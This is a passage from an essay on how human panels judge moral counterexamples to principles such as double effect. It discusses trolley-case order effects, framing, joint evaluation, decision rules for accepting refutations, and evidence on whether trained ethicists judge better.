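| Ratings used | Push | Switch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgments only | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Second judgments only | 5.2 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Both pooled | 5.3 | 3.7 | about 1.6 |

The Switch averages include people who saw Drop instead of Push. This doesn't matter for first judgments, since those people hadn't seen Drop yet, but it makes the other two gaps approximate.

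A researcher who used only first judgments would conclude that people see a large moral difference between the cases. Counterbalancing shrinks that difference by almost a third. The pooled gap of 1.6 is halfway between the unprimed gap and the primed one because half of the judgments came from each position. Being judged second raised the rating of Switch by 1.0 and lowered that of Push by 0.3. These shifts don't cancel out when the two orders are pooled, because both brought the cases closer together.

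Whether this changes a panel's decision depends on how close the case is to the cutoff. Suppose, as before, that a case counts against the numbers principle when its average rating reaches 5. Push reaches 5 and Drop falls short in either position, so order doesn't change the decision for either case.

Suppose the generator is attacking the doctrine of double effect, which permits Switch. The attack succeeds only if the panel finds that flipping the switch is wrong, which requires an average rating above the neutral point, 4. If the generator shows everybody Push and then Switch, the average for Switch is 4.2 and the doctrine appears refuted. Counterbalancing lowers the average to 3.7, so the defence works in this case.

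Counterbalancing works less well with a longer list of cases. Ten cases have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so organisers normally use a small balanced set instead. Ten orders are enough to put every case in every position once and immediately after each of the other nine once. Switch then comes first for one judge in ten and follows another case for the remaining nine.

If the other nine cases all describe acts that people condemn, nine judges in ten read Switch immediately after one of them. If each of those cases raises Switch's rating by a point, as in the 2015 study, the counterbalanced average is 3.2 + 0.9 = 4.1. The false refutation then reappears even though the order was perfectly balanced. With only four condemned acts among the other nine cases, the average would be 3.6. These figures assume that only the case immediately before Switch matters and that the other condemned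 acts are as influential as Push and Drop. Still, a generator used to find refutations of permissive principles will naturally produce many cases about horrible acts, and counterbalancing changes only the order in which judges read them.

Counterbalancing is most useful for measuring order effects. If Switch gets 3.2 from judges who saw it first and 4.2 from judges who saw it second, organisers know that the verdict depends on when judges see the case, which they could not learn from a single fixed order. They should report the two figures separately, because the pooled average hides the difference.

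But small panels can't do this reliably. With ten judges in each order, the chance of detecting a shift as large as that of Switch is about one in four, so a panel of 20 that finds no order effect has only weak evidence that there isn't one. To raise that chance to 80%, organisers need about 40 judges in each order. For a shift as small as that of Push, they would need nearly 500 in each.

### Other ways to deal with order

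If only the immediately preceding case matters, organisers could put a harmless filler case between Push and Switch, but it is difficult to find one that is actually harmless. In the 2012 study, the order of the moral luck cases changed philosophers' endorsement of double effect, a principle with no obvious connection to luck. The teacup experiment suggests that a filler describing a perfectly acceptable act could make the next act look more acceptable, and Mihailov and colleagues point out that policymakers could exploit this.

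Even a filler that describes nothing wicked can distort later judgments. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, reported that people stopped finding Switch permissible after reading a version about sacrificing yourself. Organisers would therefore have to test each filler on separate judges. Fillers also take time, around 35 to 50 seconds each at the speed of the 2015 respondents who weren't told to reflect, and judges presumably get worse as they tire.

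The 15-second wait in the 2015 study didn't help, but it came between reading a case and answering, to encourage thought. It didn't test whether a long break between two cases would let the influence of the first one fade. There is some reason to doubt that it would, since the Transplant case described earlier was still lowering people's agreement with a principle six hours later. But that was a change in belief about a principle, which may well last longer than an order effect on a single case. Long breaks also cause some judges to drop out, as happened in the Transplant experiments.

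Giving each judge only one case prevents order effects within the session, because no earlier case can influence the verdict. But organisers who want 50 verdicts on each of ten cases then need 500 judges instead of 50.

Showing each judge only one case also makes it impossible to see when a judge contradicts themselves. Andow (2019) ran into this problem in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?* Participants in one experiment read a single trolley case and said whether saving the five counted in favour of the act and whether the one death counted against it. Fewer people accepted the first claim in the Push-like case than in Switch, even though five people are saved in both. But no participant had been inconsistent, because each had answered about only one case. When a follow-up experiment showed everyone both cases, 20% gave inconsistent answers about the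 lives saved and 17% about the death.

Another drawback of isolated judgments is that a judge who sees only one case has nothing to compare it with. The next section discusses framing and joint evaluation, including whether comparison improves or distorts the verdict.

Organisers can give each judge several cases in a counterbalanced order but count only each judge's first judgment towards a verdict. They can use the later judgments to measure order effects and catch inconsistencies. This is probably the best compromise for a large panel, but it excludes half of the judgments from the verdicts when each judge sees two cases, and nine-tenths when each sees ten.

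For Switch, a shift of 1.0 at d = 0.62 implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. With 100 judges and two cases, 50 judges rate Switch first, and the average of their ratings has a typical sampling error of 0.23. Pooling all 100 ratings reduces the sampling error to 0.16 but makes the average half a point too high, and adding judges does not correct this bias. If the aim is to estimate the unprimed verdict, pooling is more accurate only on panels of about ten judges or fewer, where the reduction in random error outweighs the bias.

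Even a participant's first judgment in a session may be influenced by cases they encountered before it. Andow notes that Loop, the version in which the side track curves back towards the five, gets lower permissibility ratings after Push than after Switch. The philosopher Michael Otsuka, also commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, quoted his own earlier suggestion that moral philosophers accept Loop partly because Thomson introduced it to them alongside Switch. When Otsuka showed undergraduates a footbridge case followed by a looping version of it, most of those who voted judged both impermissible. In an online test that counted only each person's first response, people split evenly on a case much like Loop.

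A show of hands in a lecture is weak evidence, and people who take online morality tests differ from philosophers in many ways besides their reading history. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relationship between the order in which authors presented the cases and the views they defended.

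## Does showing a case in several ways expose a manipulated verdict?

A generator that can't control what judges read before a case still controls the wording of the case. Organisers can respond by showing the case in more than one way, but this can mean two quite different practices.

One practice is to redescribe the case without changing its facts. For example, "you can save five people by flipping the switch, which will kill one" becomes "you can kill one person by flipping the switch, which will save five". If the verdict changes more than chance would explain, the wording changed it. The other practice is joint evaluation, in which judges see two cases with different facts, such as Push and Drop, side by side and have to decide whether the difference matters.

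Redescribing a case and comparing it with another case expose different tricks. If touching the hiker is a trick, redescribing Push can't expose it, because every faithful description of Push includes a push. Comparing Push with Drop won't expose loaded language that appears in both. A manipulative case, as defined earlier, is one where a feature affected the verdict and shouldn't have. Redescribing the case shows whether a feature of the text affected the verdict, while comparison lets judges say whether a difference in the facts should have affected it.

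### Same facts, different words

Most research on redescription is about valence framing, which means describing an outcome in terms of gains or losses. The disaster cases that philosophers judged in 2015 are variations on psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's disease problem. In the original, 72% of participants preferred the safe program under the "saved" wording and only 22% under the "die" wording.

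*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 such experiments with 49,564 participants. In experiments where different people read each description, the average effect was d = 0.50. That is probably too high, because small studies with weak results were missing from the published literature and a suspicious number of results fell right at the threshold of statistical significance. The researchers estimated what the missing studies would have found, added 93 hypothetical results, and got d = 0.22. This correction assumes that results scatter symmetrically around the average, so 0.22 is also a rough estimate.

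On the seven-point trolley scale, the uncorrected effect of 0.50 would be about 0.85 points and the corrected effect of 0.22 would be about 0.4. Suppose one wording raises the earlier averages for Push (5.3) and Drop (4.5) by half the effect, another lowers them by half, and the panel's cutoff is still 5. With the corrected effect, Push stays above 5 and Drop stays below it under both wordings. With the uncorrected effect, a gentle description of Push lowers its average to about 4.9, and the refutation no longer holds.

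These figures come mostly from one story, though. Of the 243 effect sizes that the researchers sorted by scenario, 207 came from the disease problem or a variation on it. Judging by the averages reported for each group, the other 36 had an effect of roughly 0.3 before any correction for publication bias, though this estimate is crude because a meta-analysis doesn't weight all results equally. The disease problem also asks which program you would "favor", which is arguably a question about preference. Demaree-Cotton left out Tversky and Kahneman's results for that reason. So the effect on a typical case from a generator may well be smaller than the overall figure.

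Older experiments on "kill" and "save" wordings fit this. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) found that wording could influence people's choices in dilemmas, but the effects were sometimes small and sometimes absent. Still, research on framing has held up much better than research on priming, the supposed influence of subtle cues on judgment, where many famous results failed to replicate (Experimental Philosophy Blog).

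A generator can search for wordings with larger effects than the average. In McDonald and colleagues' data, the true effects varied between experiments with a standard deviation of about 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 assumed earlier for a search over wordings. If 100 wordings varied that much around an average of 0.22, the strongest would have an effect of about 1.0. That figure is closer to an upper limit than a prediction, because part of the variation must come from differences between scenarios and participants, which a generator can't change by rewording one case.

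A panel can also reword only the question at the end of a case. One experiment with 15 short stories randomly assigned people to judge whether acts were "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", with or without "morally" in front. The choice of word made only a small difference.

A panel should care about the question's wording anyway, because these words don't mean the same thing. The title of a later paper on wording effects, *It's not right but it's permitted*, describes a coherent opinion. The numbers principle permits killing one person to save five. Someone who rates that act 5 out of 7 for moral badness might still think it permissible, and then the rating wouldn't contradict the principle. Organisers can avoid this mismatch by asking the question in the principle's own terms.

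### When the same person reads both versions

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that between-subjects designs alone can't accurately measure the extent of framing effects. They tested four types of framing by giving the same people both versions, and concluded that the results strengthen the argument that some moral judgments are unreliable.

McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles that used this design, with an average effect of d = 0.67. This figure isn't comparable with the one for people who see only one version, because in a within-subjects design researchers divide the average change by the spread of individual changes instead of the spread of ratings. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that framing works better on people who see both versions.

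Counting changed verdicts has a further problem, because people also change their verdicts when the case stays essentially the same. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* provides a baseline. Its 288 participants rated six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, then rated them again 6 to 8 days later with only the characters' names changed. On average, 49% of ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale, from "should do it" to "should not do it" or the reverse. These reversals were large, averaging about 3.6 points on a seven-point scale. More than half of the participants reversed at least one of their six verdicts.

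The rate was 8% for a version of Transplant, 10% for a version of Push, and 20% for a case where you redirect poison gas from five workers to one, which closely resembles Switch.

Suppose 100 judges read Push under two wordings a week apart. About ten would reverse their verdict even if the wording had no effect, perhaps five in each direction. If 15 judges reverse towards condemning the act under the "kill" wording and five reverse the other way, the evidence for a framing effect is the difference between 15 and five, and the total of 20 would exaggerate it. Showing both versions in one session should reduce random change, because judges will remember their first answer. But they may also repeat that answer to be consistent, which would hide a real framing effect.

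### Is it enough that most verdicts survive?

The philosopher Sinnott-Armstrong co-wrote all three papers just discussed, and he has a stake in the results. He has long argued that framing effects undermine moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without support from any other belief.

Demaree-Cotton sets out the argument as follows. If we form judgments in circumstances where they are unreliable, and we ought to know this, then they need support from elsewhere. Judgments subject to framing effects are unreliable, since contrary verdicts on the same facts can't both be right. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances, and we ought to know this. So in those circumstances, our intuitions aren't justified on their own.

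Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but argues that framing makes a judgment unreliable only if the frame is sufficiently likely to change the verdict. Across 30 statistically significant framing effects from published experiments, an average of 80% of participants (range 60% to 96%) would have given the same verdict under the other frame. Most of these verdicts look much more reliable than one of Sinnott-Armstrong's own examples of an unjustified belief, which has a 45% chance of being wrong.

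McDonald and colleagues reply that Demaree-Cotton's review missed many studies, and that a difference between two groups doesn't tell you the chance that any one person would change their verdict. The second criticism is fair, because opposite changes cancel out in a group comparison. But they also describe the review as mainly about valence framing, which looks like a mistake. Of the 30 effects, 26 come from changing the order of cases and the other four from changing the agent from "you" to a named person. So the two sides are partly arguing from different evidence, and the 80% figure is little evidence about the effect of wording such as "kill" and "save".

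Even if the figure were right for every kind of framing, it would be less reassuring for a panel than for people making everyday judgments. Demaree-Cotton treats it as random which frame a person meets and how they respond. If the frame decides 20% of verdicts and each frame is equally common, about half of those verdicts will be right by luck, leaving an error rate of 10%. But a generator can always choose the frame that favours its case, and then all 20% of the verdicts can be wrong. That could turn a 45% minority against the principle into a 65% majority, even though four judges in five would have given the same verdict under either wording.

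A generator can also combine frames. Demaree-Cotton considers this objection and finds no experiments that settle it. If three frames acted independently and each left 80% of verdicts unchanged, only about half of verdicts would stay the same under all three.

Andow (2016) argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that even if framing rarely changes which intuitions we have, it can change how strong they are, and that this alone is a problem for moral philosophy. It is certainly a problem for a panel that averages ratings, because a judge who goes from 5 to 6 raises the average despite having thought the act was bad all along. If a vivid description of Drop had that effect on half of the judges and none on the rest, the average would rise from 4.5 to 5 and the panel would count a refutation, even though no judge had changed sides. Yes-or-no votes would prevent this, but organisers would no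 longer know how close each judge was to the line.

Demaree-Cotton also cites research outside ethics in which framing effects shrank or disappeared when people held strong attitudes, but this helps little with the unfamiliar cases a generator produces.

A panel can still be useful even if Sinnott-Armstrong is right. He concludes that some intuitions need independent support, and one way to look for it is to ask other judges about other descriptions of the same case.

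### Writing the new versions

Good reframings have to change the wording without changing what happens. Consider these two descriptions of Push:

- "You can save five people by pushing the hiker into the path of the trolley. He will die."
- "You can kill the hiker by pushing him into the path of the trolley. Five people will live."

Both versions say who dies, who lives and what you do. "You can use the hiker's backpack to stop the trolley" is a bad rewrite because it leaves out his death. "The hiker falls and stops the trolley" is worse because it leaves out that you push him.

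A cautious organiser would keep the agent the same in every version of a case, because changing the agent may change more than the framing. In an experiment that Demaree-Cotton reviews, 65% of people thought it permissible for "you" to divert the trolley, and 90% thought it permissible for "John". Judges know a lot about their own motives, abilities and likely guilt but nothing about John's, so Demaree-Cotton doubts that the two versions differ only in framing.

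Organisers can also write one balanced version of a case instead of several slanted ones. *Moral judgment reloaded*, which presents a standard set of dilemmas for researchers, uses both "kill" and "save" to describe each act and its consequences, then leaves both words out of the question. In one dilemma, the question asks about *throwing* an injured person out and *keeping* the others in the air. A balanced version is a sensible default for the panel's official verdict, but organisers also need the slanted versions to see how much the wording matters.

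A language model can write these rewrites in bulk, but somebody has to check them. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, the 2026 paper that had a model alter details of dilemmas, two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites, and 94% passed every check. With a sample of that size, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 3% to 12%. If the rate is 6% and failures are independent, a panel that used four rewrites of each case would have at least one faulty rewrite in 22% of its cases. Somebody should therefore check every rewrite on which a verdict depends, not just a sample.

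The checkers may overlook a changed fact, especially if they already know what the case is supposed to say. One remedy would be to give each version to a few readers who aren't judging the case and ask them factual questions, such as who dies if you act, who dies if you don't, and whether anyone consents. If readers of two versions give different answers, the versions don't describe the same case. This test would also show when a reader takes "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200".

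### Two cases on one screen

Rewording a case doesn't change its facts, so a panel can't learn from rewording Push whether the push itself is improperly influencing the verdict. To learn that, judges need to compare Push with another case.

*Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. Participants rated every case twice on a six-point scale. In the second round, one group saw the cases separately again, and another saw each pair on one screen. A third group also saw the pairs together, but first looked at their own earlier ratings and said whether these were consistent.

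In the first round, 62% of pairs got two different ratings, counting differences as small as one point. The average gap within a pair was about one point. In the retest study, 49% of ratings changed when people judged the same dilemma again a week later, so much of the inconsistency within pairs may be ordinary noise.

| Second round | Inconsistent pairs where the gap shrank | Inconsistent pairs where the gap vanished | Average fall in inconsistency score |
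|---|---|---|---|
| Cases shown separately | 56% | 38% | 23% |
| Cases shown together | 68% | 52% | 38% |
| Together, after a question about consistency | 66% | 51% | 48% |

Seeing the cases together clearly helped, but people improved more than half as much when they judged the cases separately again. The extra question made no statistically significant difference. Many people did not correct inconsistencies even after acknowledging them.

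Having judges check one another might help. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 814 and 1,623 people in the UK, in which participants were better at spotting inconsistencies in other people's judgments than in their own. They also spent longer on other people's judgments, but the extra time explained only a small part of the difference. An organiser could give each judge's verdicts on Push and Drop to another judge and ask whether the verdicts are consistent.

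Consistent answers can still be wrong, though, and the experiment provides no independent way to determine which consistent answer is right. Seeing two cases on one screen may also have led some participants to conclude that the researchers wanted the same answer for both.

### Comparison takes sides

Joint evaluation seems to help judges notice their mistakes, but it also changes which considerations get the most weight and can reverse a moral ranking.

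*Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 participants in total. One comparison used two cases. In the first, an agent directly kills one person to save many others. In the second, an agent kills one person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save only a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they evaluated the cases separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they evaluated them together.

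A plausible explanation is that some features are hard to assess alone. Direct killing is shocking without any comparison, but it's hard to judge whether saving 20 people is a lot until you see a case where the agent saves only three.

A generator might attack the principle that killing someone directly is always worse than killing them indirectly. If the panel judges these two cases together, the principle appears false, but the same cases, with identical wording, appear to support it when judged separately.

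When people judge the trolley cases separately, most accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the man off the footbridge, which fits the intention principle behind double effect. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, At Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2018) similarly found that people abandoned this principle when they saw the two cases side by side.

A critic of double effect will say that joint evaluation exposed an illusion. People who saw both cases had more information, and a sound moral distinction should still seem right when people compare the cases it is meant to distinguish. If the intention principle seems right only when people judge those cases separately, that is a serious reason to doubt it.

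A defender of double effect can answer that the comparison is unfair. Anyone can see at a glance that one person dies and five live in both cases, and putting the cases side by side makes this even easier to see. The difference between intending a death and foreseeing it is harder to see. A procedure that favours whatever is easiest to compare will therefore tend to favour theories that count outcomes over theories based on intentions, rights or promises, regardless of which theories are true.

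The evidence can't settle which mode gives the better verdict, because that requires some independent view of which verdict is correct. Separate evaluation isn't neutral either, because it gives more weight to features that are striking on their own, such as physical contact, and a generator can easily supply those.

The choice of comparison case can also affect the verdict. A defender of the numbers principle might put Push next to Switch to highlight the identical death tolls, while an opponent might put it next to a version in which the hiker volunteers to jump, to highlight his lack of consent in Push. If the generator picks the partner case, joint evaluation gives it a new way to manipulate the panel. Organisers could limit this by using more than one partner case and setting a selection rule in advance, such as requiring each partner to differ in exactly one fact.

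It is probably safest to have the judges reach a verdict on each case separately, then show them both cases together and ask only whether a particular difference matters, such as pushing the hiker by hand instead of opening a trapdoor. Comparing the cases will still bias their answer, but the bias will affect only a judgment about relevance, which everyone can see and dispute, instead of changing the verdict unnoticed.

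### Deciding what to accept

After the panel has rated several descriptions of a case, organisers need a rule for turning the results into a decision. They could accept a refutation only if it succeeds under every wording. A more lenient rule is to pool all the ratings and use the average.

The rules behave very differently on a small panel. Suppose 20 different judges read each wording, their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.7, and the cutoff is 5. A sound counterexample has a true average of 5.3 under every wording. A manipulative case has a true average of 5.2 under the generator's favourite wording but only 4.5 under any other. The chance that the panel accepts each case is then:

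| Wordings used | Sound case, must pass every wording | Manipulative case, must pass every wording | Sound case, pooled average | Manipulative case, pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 70% | 79% | 70% |
| 2 | 62% | 7% | 87% | 29% |
| 3 | 48% | 0.6% | 91% | 11% |
| 4 | 38% | under 0.1% | 94% | 4% |

The strict rule is very effective at stopping the manipulative case, and most of that effect comes from adding a second wording. But with four wordings, the panel misses a sound counterexample 62% of the time, because chance alone pushes one of the four averages below 5 even though framing has no effect on that case. Pooling avoids this because each additional group of judges makes the overall average more precise.

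The illustrative panel from the first section accepted 9 sound cases and 50 unsound ones. If all 50 had succeeded through their wording, in the way assumed here, a second round with four wordings and a pooled average would keep 8 or 9 of the sound cases and about 2 of the unsound ones. The share of accepted cases that are sound would rise from 15% to about 80%. The strict rule would raise that share to 99% but keep only 3 or 4 of the 9 sound cases.

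Pooling can still fail if one very powerful wording raises the average enough to offset the others. With four wordings, the generator's chosen wording would have to raise the average by two points to bring the manipulative case up to the cutoff. That is about 1.2 standard deviations, a little more than the best of 100 wordings achieved in the calculation above, so it may still be achievable.

The strict rule also gives a veto to whoever rewrites the case, which is a worse problem if anyone involved has an interest in the result. Someone protecting the numbers principle could keep producing bland descriptions of a sound counterexample until one scored below 5. Organisers should therefore fix the number of rewrites beforehand and have them written by someone who gains nothing from either verdict.

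Organisers can also decline to make a single decision and report the spread, for instance by saying that a case averaged between 4.6 and 5.4 depending on how they described it. This is more honest about borderline cases, and readers can apply their own standard. But small panels produce a wide spread from chance alone. If four groups of 20 judges read exactly the same text, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about 0.8 points. A reported range means little without that figure beside it, and somebody who has to sort through 1,000 cases will end up needing a cutoff anyway. (How many judges it takes to detect a framing effect is a separate calculation, made later for a complete panel.)

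All these rules test only the wordings that somebody thought to write. If every version mentions the hiker's screams, a verdict that depends on the screams will look stable. The same is true of anything built into the facts. Push could pass under every wording, with a narrow spread, even if judges opposed it only because it involves the touch of a hand.

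## Do trained moral philosophers make better judges?

Moral philosophers seem especially well suited to catch a verdict that depends only on physical contact. They spend years on cases like Push and Switch, and much of their training consists of asking which detail makes the difference.

The expertise defence claims that training in moral philosophy makes philosophers' verdicts more trustworthy. It began as a reply to experiments on how the framing and order of cases affect judgements. Defenders pointed out that most early experiments tested undergraduates, whose poor intuitions about falling objects are no reason to doubt physics. The evidence gives little support for filling a panel with ethicists, as the defence would imply, although they may still be very useful for checking cases.

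### Why training might help

In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen quotes Timothy Williamson's view that we should presume philosophers are substantially better at thought experiments than laypeople. Williamson's reason is that judging a thought experiment is a special case of constructing and evaluating an argument. Critics agree that philosophical training improves people's arguments, so they should explain why it wouldn't also help people judge trolley cases. Kirk Ludwig argues in *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments* that surveys give no good reason to doubt philosophers' traditional way of consulting their own judgment.

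Kauppinen makes the claim more specific by separating three mistakes that a judge can make:

- A construal error is a failure to grasp the case, such as not noticing that the hiker in Push never agreed to help.
- A focusing error is a response to something superficial, and Kauppinen's examples include condemning Push because of the physical contact.
- A classificatory error is a failure to apply the right category to a case that one has understood.

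Philosophers regularly practise avoiding the first two. For the third, they have distinctions that most people lack. An ethicist who feels torn about Switch can say that flipping the switch infringes the one man's right not to be killed but is still permissible, whereas a layperson may have only the feeling of being torn.

The usual reply is that moral philosophers don't get the feedback they would need to improve their judgment. Chess players and musicians improve because they find out quickly and clearly, thousands of times over, when they have made a mistake. When a philosopher wrongly judges an act permissible, colleagues may object, but they have no definitive way to check the answer either.

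Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, uses chess as a benchmark for mastery, where an average club player beats an average international master in about 0.6% of games. Experiments on philosophers' verdicts have found no gap close to that size. In one study of six thought experiments from outside ethics, philosophers and laypeople gave significantly different verdicts on only three. Horvath helped to set out the expertise defence in 2010 but now calls this kind of expertise "largely a myth".

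Ethicists could be good panellists without such mastery, though, if they were harder to distract. Horvath doubts that people can become harder to distract without it, partly because one study found that the order of chess problems affected masters but not grandmasters. If that pattern is general, people become resistant to distraction only at a level of skill that philosophers show no sign of reaching. But this is a single study of chess, and researchers can test ethicists directly.

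### Five biases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that the order effects described earlier were no smaller in ethicists. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann then tested a wider range of influences, which they describe in a guest post for Daily Nous. Their experts had a master's degree or PhD in philosophy and either specialised in moral philosophy or claimed competence in it. In the preregistered experiment, each participant judged five scenarios whose details were written to either raise or lower agreement with a moral claim.

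In the scenario called Focus, a shark is swimming towards five swimmers. Carl can lure it away by making noise, but it will then kill a fisherman. Half the participants read that Carl should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". The others read the same claim, but it mentioned the fisherman's death instead of the rescue.

| Scenario | What varied | Laypeople | Ethicists |
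|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Whether the question mentions the rescue or the death | Clear effect | None detected |
| Prospect | Whether a disease program is described by lives saved or lost | Clear effect | Clear effect |
| Accounting | How people mentally group gains and losses | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| Perspective | Whether the judge is the agent or an observer | None detected | None detected |
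| Decoy | Whether an extra, inferior option makes another look good | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |

"Weak evidence" here means the result was statistically significant only under a lenient test, which assumes any shift goes in the predicted direction.

Across all five scenarios, the framing influenced both ethicists and laypeople. It influenced laypeople somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment could have missed a modest advantage for ethicists.

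The Focus result is the best evidence for such an advantage, which would be useful because a generator can easily write "kill" or "save" into a question. But a clear effect in one group and none in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. When Schwitzgebel asked about this in the comments, Wiegmann acknowledged that the Focus result would not survive a correction for testing several effects at once, but would still bet on it replicating.

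Another weakness of the design is that everyone saw the scenarios in the same order, and a participant who got the favourable version of one got the favourable version of all five. Earlier scenarios could therefore have contributed to the shifts in later ones. This matters most for Accounting and Decoy, where the evidence was already weak. It probably doesn't explain the ethicists' shift in Prospect, since only Focus came before it, and Focus hadn't detectably moved them.

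Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that nobody can predict by reflection alone which biases ethicists will resist. An organiser therefore can't treat a degree in ethics as a substitute for testing the judges.

### Options that nobody needs

A generator or defender that can't change the wording of Push might still be able to add to the list of available actions. The philosopher Peter Unger predicted that extra options would make people accept pushing the man. An early test, *When killing the heavy man seems right*, found no significant effect with Unger's own materials but found one with adapted materials.

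Wiegmann, Horvath and Karina Meyer included professional ethicists in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*. In one case, which resembled Push, nine people were in danger and the only options were to push one man or do nothing. The other case kept both options and added four more, such as dropping two people through a trapdoor or redirecting another train and killing four.

According to Kauppinen, 32% of ethicists accepted pushing the man when they saw the two-option case first. Among those who saw the six-option case first, 49% accepted pushing him in that case, and 55% then accepted it in the two-option case. A panel of ethicists that decided by majority would therefore treat the two-option case as refuting the numbers principle if they saw it first (68% against pushing), but not if they saw it after the six-option case (45% against).

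The extra options can't justify the 55%, because they were gone by then. They could perhaps justify the 49%, if they bear on whether pushing is permissible.

Kauppinen suggests that the option of dropping two people is a decoy that makes pushing one man look good, and that judges who can't weigh six options at once rely on this easy comparison. Horvath reports that the difference between starting with two options and starting with six was highly significant in ethicists and not significant in laypeople. That doesn't show that ethicists are more susceptible, for the same reason that the Focus result doesn't show that they are less so. The paper claims only that ethicists were no less susceptible than laypeople.

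### You, or Jim

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, adapted a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a botanist wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to release the others if the botanist shoots one. The botanist was "you" for some participants and "Jim" for others. All of them then said whether the botanist was morally obliged to shoot.

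Among 40 undergraduates, 19% said that they themselves would be obliged to shoot, and 53% said that Jim would. The pattern was reversed among 62 philosophers with PhDs, of whom 36% said that they would be obliged to shoot and 9% said that Jim would. In a version of Switch, 89% of another group of philosophers thought it permissible for "you" to divert the trolley, and 64% thought it permissible for "John". Earlier researchers had found the opposite pattern in undergraduates.

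This result would count against the expertise defence if it were solid, since training would have replaced one bias with its opposite, but the samples were small. If the 62 philosophers were split about evenly, the gap between 36% and 9% amounts to roughly eight people. Horvath and Wiegmann tested the same kind of effect in their Perspective scenario, with much greater statistical power, and found no effect in either group. Tobia and colleagues also acknowledge that they surveyed philosophers of every kind, so their results are weak evidence about ethicists in particular. An organiser can reasonably set this study aside.

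A study of intuitions and expertise by Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe may provide newer evidence. They were recruiting philosophers for it on 30 July 2026 (Bauer, 2026, *Survey*).

### Are the experiments unfair to philosophers?

Kauppinen thinks trained moral philosophers make better judges. They normally consider a case while working on a particular question, with rival principles and several related cases in mind. In an anonymous survey, they read a bare story, don't know what depends on their answer, and have every reason to finish quickly. Kauppinen expects that philosophers working in their usual way would be much harder to sway.

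This may be right about philosophy, but it doesn't support having ethicists vote on a panel. Asking panel judges to rate a series of bare cases repeats the conditions of the survey. To get the benefit Kauppinen describes, the organiser would have to tell the judges which principle each case tests. But Kauppinen also cites Rini's warning that philosophers' prior commitments are often most likely to bias them in the same conditions where they are best placed to judge a case.

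Nor has anyone shown that the benefit exists. Kauppinen doubts that researchers can test for this kind of expertise except by using their own judgment to assess other people's. That seems too pessimistic, because researchers could give ethicists the full theoretical background, vary the wording or order of the cases at random, and see whether the usual shifts in judgment get smaller.

Kauppinen also relies on philosophers to correct each other. Someone will soon demand a reason for an odd verdict, so bad verdicts shouldn't survive for long. An example from the theory of knowledge is awkward for this view. Suppose you look at a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes. The textbook verdict is that you don't know it is a barn. But when Horvath and Wiegmann surveyed expert epistemologists about such cases in 2016, the average answer was that you do know. So a verdict can become the textbook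 one even if most experts don't share it.

### What else might expertise add?

All of these experiments measured whether philosophers' verdicts stay put. A panel has other uses for a philosopher. One is to spot a confound, meaning two features that change together so that nobody can tell which of them produced the verdict. Push differs from Switch in at least two ways, because you use your hands and because the victim's body stops the trolley. Drop and Kamm's Lazy Susan separate these features:

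| | The victim's body stops the trolley | The victim is only in the way |
|---|---|---|
| You push | Push | Lazy Susan |
| You act from a distance | Drop | Switch |

To draw this table, someone has to notice the second difference and think of a case that isolates it, but their intuitions don't have to be trustworthy. Philosophers like Kamm have made careers of finding such differences and cases.

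Philosophers may also know the standard replies to a case and be able to work out what a principle implies. They sometimes recognise that a case is too weak to use. Kauppinen's example is Jeff McMahan, who argues that a pedestrian may kill a careful driver in self-defence if the driver's car is about to kill her in a freak accident. This verdict supports McMahan's theory, but he warns that it is "not the kind of case against which we can usefully test a theory's implications", because most people's intuitions about it are weak.

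The objection about feedback has much less force here, because philosophers do get corrected on these skills, even if they don't get corrected on their verdicts. If an ethicist claims that a case confounds two features, colleagues can check the claim within minutes, and a student who misstates what a principle implies will usually be corrected in the same seminar.

There is little direct evidence, however. The study of six thought experiments from outside ethics also tested how well people interpreted the cases, including whether they could tell which details were relevant. Philosophers and laypeople differed significantly, but Horvath describes their overall patterns of response as fairly similar. Drucker and Mahowald's work on definitions at least involved the right kind of task, judging counterexamples. Raters with philosophical training or expertise accepted far fewer counterexamples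 than the AI judge did, but no untrained people rated the same ones, so the raters may not have been strict because of their training.

Philosophers themselves draw a similar distinction. In the global survey reported in *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, they widely agreed that philosophers are better at analysing moral matters. They were more divided over whether philosophers are better at judging them, though most credited the profession with both abilities. People's opinions of their own profession are poor evidence that it has a skill, so their doubts about judgment are more informative than their confidence.

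### What experts cost a panel

Ethicists know the literature, so they may give a new case that resembles Transplant the verdict they remember for Transplant. Their answers would then look stable even though they hadn't judged the new case afresh.

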